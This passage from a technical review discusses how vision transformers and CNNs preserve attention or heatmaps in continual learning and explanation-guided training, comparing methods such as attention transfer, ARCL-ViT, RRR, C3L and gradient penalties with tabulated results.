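| iNaturalist 2017 | 49.7% | 69.1% | 69.3% | 75.9% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 64.3% | 71.8% | 74.1% | 79.9% |
| iNaturalist 2019 | 66.2% | 77.9% | 80.0% | 83.8% |

On ImageNet, attention copy recovered 78% of the benefit of pretraining, and distillation recovered all of it. The particular attention patterns mattered, because students that copied or distilled attention from an untrained teacher reached only 72.7% and 76.3% accuracy, well below training from scratch. The teacher's values also carried useful information, since a student that copied them and computed its own attention weights reached 84.4% accuracy, recovering about half of the benefit.

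Attention transfer worked less well when the teacher and student were trained on different photographs. On iNaturalist, even distillation was 4 to 7 points behind fine-tuning. When the teacher was trained on COCO photographs, attention copy reached 83.1% on ImageNet, about the same as training from scratch, while fine-tuning reached 85.2%. The distilled student matched the fine-tuned network's accuracy on ImageNet but did worse on unusual images. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, it scored 56.8%, compared with 59.6% for the fine-tuned network.

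Li and colleagues used a similarity score to compare internal features and found that the students' features differed from the fine-tuned network's about as much as those of a network trained from scratch. Averaging the predictions of the distilled student and the fine-tuned network raised accuracy to 86.3%, which suggests that they made different mistakes. Some of the difference in features may come from fine-tuning, which changes the teacher's own features. The similarity score can also miss information that two networks store in different forms. Even so, this is good evidence that networks can share most of their attention patterns and still compute quite different things from the patches.

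Whether a student can use a teacher's attention also depends on the student's design. In *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried 20 teachers from 11 families of vision transformer. Attention from seven families helped a standard student, but attention from the other four left it up to 5.1 points worse than a student trained from scratch. Those four families have components that the standard student lacks, such as a learned scaling of each layer's output. When Qin and colleagues added the missing components to the student, with random starting values, attention from all four families helped.

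They also checked whether the teachers' attention picked out the object in a photograph. One teacher that failed scored 69.8% on this measure and one that succeeded scored 51.6%, so how well attention picked out the object was a poor guide to whether the student could use it. Incremental learners avoid the mismatch because the teacher and student share a design.

### Attention penalties against forgetting

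Researchers began testing attention as a protection against forgetting soon after vision transformers became popular. Pelosin, Jha and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Exemplar-Free Continual Learning in Vision Transformers*, compared three things a network could preserve without storing old images:

- its attention scores, taken just before the softmax
- its outputs, either the final class scores or the output of each attention layer
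- its individual parameters, using a method called EWC that penalises changes to those that mattered most for earlier tasks

They added the penalties on attention scores and attention-layer outputs to ordinary distillation. After ten CIFAR-100 tasks, the best attention-score penalty and the best layer-output penalty both reached 57.3% accuracy, compared with 55.9% for distillation alone. EWC did worst, and sometimes did worse than training with no protection against forgetting. In these tests, they gave the network the task each image came from, which makes the tests easier than most of the others here.

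Preserving attention scores worked about as well as preserving the layer outputs, which depend on both the attention weights and the values. A tighter constraint could lower accuracy. Pelosin and colleagues normally compared only totals along the rows and columns of each layer's outputs. When they required every output to match, accuracy fell to 54.6%, below that of ordinary distillation.

They also noticed that an ordinary penalty discourages the network from attending to anything new. Their best versions penalised only losses of attention. For example, if a row's old total was 3, a new total of 1 would incur a penalty, but a new total of 5 would not.

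### Masking the gradients

*Attention Retention for Continual Learning with Vision Transformers*, published in February 2026, has no attention penalty. Its method, ARCL-ViT, blocks some of the updates that might change attention on old images. It starts with a pretrained transformer and trains only the classifier and the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. It works as follows:

1. After each task, run that task's images through the network and combine the attention weights up to each layer by a version of rollout.
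2. Read off how much attention each patch receives from the class token, an extra position whose final vector goes to the classifier.
3. Sort these scores and put the threshold where the curve levels off most sharply after its rise. For scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the threshold is 0.8.
4. Make a mask with 0 for patches at or above the threshold and 1 for the rest. Average the masks over images, classes and earlier tasks, which gives values between 0 and 1.
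5. While training on the next task, multiply the gradients of the attention scores by the mask.
6. Scale each parameter update by the ratio of the masked gradient to the original one, because optimisers such as Adam don't apply raw gradients directly.

For the query matrix W_q, step 5 gives

∇W_q′ = Xᵀ(∇A ⊙ M)K / √D

where X holds the layer's inputs, ∇A the gradients of the attention scores, M the mask, K the keys and D the length of the vectors. The rule for the key matrix is similar. For the value matrix, the method masks the attention weights S and multiplies by the gradient of the layer's output F:

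∇W_v′ = Xᵀ(Sᵀ ⊙ Mᵀ)∇F

The mask protects positions, whatever they contain. If the important patches in old photographs were mostly near the centre, the method reduces the influence of the centre of every new photograph, even one with a bird in the corner. The method also can't guarantee that attention on old photographs stays the same. All patches share the same query and key matrices, so an update from the corners of new photographs can still change attention at the centre of old ones.

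In practice, the drift was small. The paper measures drift as the size of the change in an attention map divided by the size of the original map. For example, if a map goes from (3, 4, 0, 0) to (4, 3, 0, 0), the drift is √2/5, or 28%. After all ten tasks, the drift on images from the first task was 6.0% with the masks and 25.9% with plain fine-tuning.

### Do random masks work as well?

The paper tested whether the location of the masks matters, which is the kind of control missing from the published RRR experiments. One version masked random positions, as many as the attention masks covered. Another masked everything outside the attention regions. An experiment on thresholds provides one more comparison, with masks that always covered the 20% of patches with the highest attention. These are the results on ImageNet-R:

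| Masked positions | Final accuracy | Forgetting (points) | Accuracy when first learned (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.43% | 44.31 | 89.3% |
| Top 20% by attention | 76.72% | 13.86 | 89.2% |
| Attention regions, adaptive threshold | 81.17% | 4.84 | 85.5% |
| Random, same number | 73.27% | 4.22 | 77.1% |
| Outside the attention regions | 69.55% | 7.56 | 76.4% |

The last column is estimated from the other two. Forgetting is the average accuracy lost on the nine earlier tasks, so adding nine tenths of it to the final accuracy gives approximately the average accuracy just after the network learned each task.

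Random masks prevented forgetting as well as attention masks did. Forgetting was 4.22 points with random masks and 4.84 with attention masks, a difference well within the variation between runs (1.45 points for the attention masks). The figures were also close on DomainNet, a second benchmark (6.70 and 7.04).

Final accuracy was higher with the attention masks than with random masks, by 7.9 points on ImageNet-R and 4.4 on DomainNet. Choosing the attention regions seems to have helped the network learn new classes but not retain old ones, since the network with random masks was already behind by an estimated eight points or so when it first learned each task.

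The amount of the image that the masks cover may matter more for forgetting than their location. Masks on the top 20% of patches were in the right places by the paper's standard, yet the network forgot three times as much as with random masks. This would make sense if the adaptive threshold usually selects more than 20% of the patches. But location does matter for accuracy. Masking the area outside the attention regions gave the worst final accuracy of the four kinds of mask.

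The paper concludes that masking the attention regions is necessary to reduce attention drift effectively, but its comparison of masks reports only accuracy and forgetting, not drift. Measuring drift with random masks would help test this conclusion. If drift stayed near 6%, preserved attention could still be what prevents forgetting, but almost any restriction on updates might preserve attention. If drift was much higher while forgetting stayed low, the network must have retained the old classes in some other way.

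Some evidence suggests that restricting updates has a general benefit. *Pay Attention to Small Weights* (2025) tested NanoAdam, an optimiser that restricts updates but doesn't specifically protect attention. A ResNet-101, which has no attention weights, kept its accuracy on a first task while learning a second with NanoAdam, but lost much of it with AdamW, a standard optimiser. In a large vision transformer, NanoAdam also changed the query, key and value parameters of the layer examined only slightly.

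### Weights, values or both?

ARCL-ViT also masks updates to the value matrix, so its success can't be credited to preserved attention weights alone. In the two-patch example, it would discourage both the change from 1 to −1 and changes to the attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The frozen feedforward layers also limit changes in the rest of the computation. Masking only the query and key updates, and then only the value updates, would show how much each contributes.

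An earlier method from the same group partly separates them. In *Visual Prompt Tuning in Null Space for Continual Learning*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) froze a pretrained transformer and trained only prompts, which are extra vectors added alongside the image patches in each layer. To keep an attention layer's output the same for old images, they set two conditions, that the attention scores stay the same and that the weighted sum of the values does too. The method removes, as far as it can, the part of each prompt update that would violate either condition.

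On ten ImageNet-R tasks, forgetting was 19.41 points with no restriction, 8.14 with only the attention scores protected, and 5.06 with the full method, which also protects the sum of the values and keeps the prompts' mean and spread steady. Protecting the attention scores therefore accounted for nearly four fifths of the reduction.

That is better evidence for preserving attention than the gradient masks provide, but the setting made success easier. The matrix that produces the values was frozen, so training could not directly reverse the value of the flicker's head as it did in the example. Protecting the scores also restricts the prompt updates in general. A fair control would restrict the updates just as much in random directions, as the random masks did for ARCL-ViT.

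## What if the preserved heatmap was wrong to begin with?

RRR stores whatever heatmap the network produces after learning a task, without checking whether the network's reasons were right, though Ebrahimi and colleagues say that matching stored heatmaps gives a network "the right reasons" for its predictions. If the network has learned to recognise flickers by the foliage behind them, and its heatmap is faithful, the stored target will highlight foliage.

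Suppose the heatmap has two cells, one for the bird and one for the foliage, and RRR stores it as (1, 4). If the network later learns to use the bird, the heatmap might become (4, 1). RRR's penalty then rises from 0 to |4 − 1| + |1 − 4| = 6, so it works against the improvement.

### The drift loop

Elisha and colleagues call this problem a self-referential drift loop and argue that it affects any method that takes its targets from the network's own heatmaps. If a network picks up a spurious feature, its stored heatmaps include that feature, and the penalty reinforces it during later tasks.

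A faithful heatmap of a faulty network is, almost by definition, a faulty target. Whether the fault grows is an empirical question. RRR never updates a stored heatmap, so its penalty can preserve a fault in the heatmap of a given photograph but has no obvious way to make it worse. For the fault to spread, the network would have to carry it over to new classes, whose heatmaps RRR stores later. LwM seems more exposed to growing faults because it replaces its teacher after every batch of classes.

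There is evidence that faults spread between tasks. Lee, Jung and Moon (2023), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on two tasks in sequence and found that a bias learned in one harmed the other, even when the other task's data didn't contain it. Methods that favour learning new tasks over retaining old ones passed more bias from the later task to the earlier one. The networks were trained without heatmap targets, so bias can spread without a drift loop. A heatmap stored before the biased task might even offer some protection.

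### Targets from named parts

C3L, the method Elisha and colleagues propose, takes its main targets from named features, such as a curved beak, instead of from the network's own heatmaps. For each stored photograph, the segmentation model SAM 3 produces a mask M, which is 1 on those features and 0 elsewhere. The network's faults cannot affect this mask.

The concept loss compares the mask with the network's heatmap S, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

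L_concept = average over stored images of BCE(S ⊙ M, M)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from a yes-or-no target. Outside the mask both terms are zero, so those pixels add nothing to the loss. Inside it, each pixel adds −log S, which is 0.11 for a brightness of 0.9 and 1.61 for a brightness of 0.2. Brightening the beak therefore lowers the loss, but brightening the foliage doesn't directly raise it.

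Elisha and colleagues expect the foliage to dim anyway, because C3L's heatmaps approximately divide up the class score, so a larger share for the beak leaves a smaller share for the foliage. They call this crowding out and present it as a hypothesis, since the division is only approximate and the scaling complicates it. In a transformer trained on ten bird tasks, the marked features' share of the score for first-task birds rose from 52% after the first task to 72% after the last, while the background's share fell from 46% to 28%.

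The other loss term covers the background:

L_stab = average over stored images of 1 − cos(S_bg, S_bg^ref)

S_bg is the current heatmap outside the mask, and S_bg^ref is the one stored earlier. The cosine ignores overall brightness. If the background goes from (2, 0) to (1, 0), the loss is 0, but if it goes to (0, 2), the loss is 1. The loss therefore lets the network rely less on the foliage but penalizes it for switching to another part of the background. The stored background comes from the network itself, so it can already contain spurious features. Elisha and colleagues acknowledge that C3L weakens these features without fully removing them.

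### Reliance and localisation

They tested reliance on spurious features with two datasets. Fitzpatrick17k contains 16,577 photographs of skin conditions, about 47% of them showing the two lightest skin types and 13% the two darkest. Split ImageNet-100C adds random noise to a larger share of one class's photographs than of the others', so a network can use the noise as a clue. A separate test used birds, and measured the overlap between each heatmap's highlighted area and the bird, as the area they share divided by the area that either covers. These are the results for ResNet-18, in percent, including two methods designed to reduce bias, BGS and BiasPruner:

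| Method | Accuracy, skin conditions | Accuracy, noisy ImageNet | Overlap with birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | 38.69 | 31.49 | 52.59 |
| BGS | 56.85 | 51.39 | 49.65 |
| BiasPruner | 58.13 | 48.52 | 50.24 |
| C3L | 60.47 | 64.19 | 58.77 |

C3L beat RRR by 22 and 33 points on the tests of reliance, and by 4 to 8 points on the five ordinary benchmarks. C3L's generally higher accuracy therefore probably doesn't explain its whole lead on the reliance tests.

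RRR localised birds better than BGS and BiasPruner, but both were 17 to 20 points more accurate than RRR on the tests of reliance. The localisation scores come from networks trained on birds, and the accuracy scores from networks trained on skin conditions or noisy photographs. The table therefore shows that a method's localisation on one dataset is a poor guide to its resistance to bias on another. It does not show that RRR's networks highlight the right things while using the wrong ones.

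Heatmaps would also have trouble showing either of these spurious features, because skin tone isn't confined to the background and this kind of noise normally covers the whole photograph, including the object. C3L's high accuracy is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the network stopped relying on backgrounds.

The comparison also leaves out plain replay, so we can't tell whether RRR's stored heatmaps made the networks more biased or just failed to reduce their bias.

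### Has anyone demonstrated the loop?

To test this directly, researchers could plant a spurious feature in the first task and then train three networks on later tasks, one with plain replay, one with RRR, and one with RRR using heatmaps from a clean network. Removing the feature from test images would show which network relied on it most. The paper by Elisha and colleagues doesn't include such an experiment, even in its appendices.

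The closest is a variant of C3L that uses the network's own earlier heatmaps as targets over the whole image. The table gives final accuracy for a vision transformer:

| Targets | Birds | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain replay) | 70.92% | 72.27% |
| The network's own earlier heatmaps | 80.13% | 80.32% |
| Named parts, without stored images | 80.94% | 79.82% |
| Full C3L | 83.65% | 82.74% |

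The network's own heatmaps were worse targets than named parts, but they still improved accuracy by eight or nine points over plain replay. If there was a harmful loop here, its effect was smaller than the benefit of the penalty. These datasets have no planted spurious feature, though, so a harmful loop might appear on other datasets.

Another experiment used only one round of training, so no loop could build up. Elisha and colleagues took networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on 2,500 photographs, five from each of 500 classes. ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, was 8.59% before this further training, 7.92% after training with RRR, and 20.15% after training with C3L. The small change with RRR is what one would expect if its targets preserve existing faults, but training on so few photographs might not have changed much anyway.

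*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026), by the same three researchers, had earlier used named parts in a single round of training. On the classes used in that training, a vision transformer's accuracy rose from 14.86% to 22.95% on ImageNet-A, and from 82.02% to 82.39% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Named parts evidently help even without a loop to break, so C3L's success in incremental learning isn't evidence that the loop exists.

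Most of the evidence for drift also comes from heatmaps. Elisha and colleagues measured localisation with Grad-CAM, and they measured crowding out with the same kind of heatmap that C3L trains. A network could learn to produce heatmaps concentrated on the beak without relying on the beak more than before. The researchers accept that better localisation is partly built into the method, and point to the accuracy results as evidence that doesn't depend on heatmaps.

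C3L also lacks a control with random masks, which Shrestha and colleagues used to show that the regions made no difference in visual question answering. When Elisha and colleagues replaced SAM 3 with an older segmentation model, accuracy on ImageNet-R fell only from 82.74% to 81.98%, even though the older model found 59% of a sample of features with wordier descriptions, compared with 86% for SAM 3. They interpret this as robustness, but the result would also fit if the exact regions mattered little. The choice of region probably has some effect, since using masks of the whole object lowered average accuracy over the task sequence from 83.92% to 81.06%.

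The masks can also come from existing annotations. On a dataset with annotated object parts, C3L reached 58.83% accuracy with those annotations and 59.12% with AI-generated masks, compared with 51.34% for RRR.

### Regions marked by people

People had been supplying such regions long before C3L. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, asked people to mark what a network should ignore. Their loss, leaving out a standard penalty on large weights, is

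L = L_C + λ Σᵢ (Aᵢ × ∂(Σₖ log pₖ)/∂xᵢ)²

L_C is the classification loss, pₖ is the probability of class k, and Aᵢ is 1 if input i is marked as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The penalty pushes the gradient towards zero at the marked inputs, but the network can still use the rest.

The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In training, the square's shade revealed the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and only 55% on the test. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, matching a network trained on normal digits. This is strong evidence because the test measured the network's behaviour, but the network was tiny and the researchers knew exactly where the false clue was.

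Ross and colleagues also had a version of their method for when nobody knows which inputs to mark. It trains one network, marks the inputs where that network's gradients are largest, and trains another that must avoid them. On the digits, this recovered normal accuracy after one repetition, though by the last repetition the networks had begun to use the squares again. RRR does the reverse and preserves the network's own heatmap. Which approach is better depends on whether the first network relied on the right inputs.

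But a small gradient doesn't guarantee that the network ignores an input. Suppose the grey square has brightness x, which is always 0 or 1 in training, and adds 3x² − 2x³ to a class score. The slope is 6x − 6x², which is zero at both values, so a penalty on the gradient would be zero too. Yet changing x from 0 to 1 raises the score by 1.

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, showed that a gradient penalty removes this kind of reliance only if the network is smooth enough. They proposed changing the marked pixels during training, searching for the changes that hurt the network most, and requiring it to give the right answer anyway. They tried this on a harder version of the digits, on photographs of plant leaves with a misleading background, and on skin lesions, where about half of the harmless ones had a coloured patch beside them. The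 table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group of images:

| Training | Digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Changed pixels | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Both | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

The gradient penalty helped on all three datasets, but changing the pixels helped more. The penalty raised accuracy on harmless skin lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1% but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 63.2%, so a doctor might well prefer the original network.

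### Do better heatmaps mean better generalisation?

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, began by assuming that networks with sensible heatmaps would do better on new data. They tested this with two sets of chest X-rays. In the first, networks detected an enlarged heart, and 90% of the sick patients in the training data came from one of two image collections. In the second, they detected pneumonia, and 90% of the sick patients in the training data were X-rayed from the same direction. The test images reversed both patterns.

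The researchers marked the relevant area of each image and tried several ways of making a ResNet-18 use it. One shuffled the pixels outside the area. Another, ActDiff, trained the network to produce similar internal features whether or not those pixels were shuffled. GradMask penalised gradients outside the area, as Ross and colleagues' method does, but took the gradients of the difference between the two class scores.

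In the table, AUC is the chance that the network gives a sick patient a higher score than a healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing. Overlap compares the gradient heatmap with the marked area:

| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled pixels | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
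| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, while its overlap fell slightly. GradMask had the best overlap but did no better than guessing, which was still better than the systematically wrong baseline. On the heart task, shuffling pixels gave the best AUC but did not improve overlap.

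Ross and colleagues' penalty may have done badly here because there were only two classes. With two classes, the gradient it penalizes equals the gradient of the score difference multiplied by 1 − 2p, where p is the probability of one class. The penalty is zero at p = 0.5, so a network can reduce it by becoming less confident instead of ignoring the marked pixels. GradMask's penalty doesn't contain this factor.

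Better heatmaps did accompany better generalisation on an artificial task, in which networks counted crosses and the false clue was a box in one corner. But X-rays from two hospitals may differ in contrast everywhere, including over the heart, and no mask can separate that clue from the disease. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always lie in a particular part of the image. They also caution that they used small medical datasets with large differences between training and test images, so the link between heatmaps and generalisation might be stronger on other datasets.

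More recent results are also mixed. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) used human annotations to train the difference between the heatmaps for two classes. Compared with ordinary heatmap training, this improved generalisation on only one task, detecting synthetic faces, where the AUC rose from 0.602 to 0.651. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) also trains heatmaps to match marked objects, and compares the resulting networks with ones trained on photographs with replaced backgrounds. This comparison is useful because anyone who has a mask can replace the background directly, so a heatmap loss is worthwhile only if it works better.

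Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, studied a penalty that needs no masks and trains a network's Grad-CAM heatmap to move with the image under flips and crops. On 3,064 brain scans, the share of heatmaps with their peak on the tumour rose from 27.24% to 36.02%. Removal tests didn't show a consistent improvement in faithfulness. Insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, deletion worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a test that removes whole regions gave 0.57 with and without the penalty.

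Earlier researchers found that a network can predict the type of tumour in these scans without using the tumour. For pituitary tumours, the network trained with the penalty was right 94% of the time, but its heatmap peaked on the tumour in only 13% of scans. If the network was using something else, a heatmap that moved onto the tumour would be less faithful to its reasoning.
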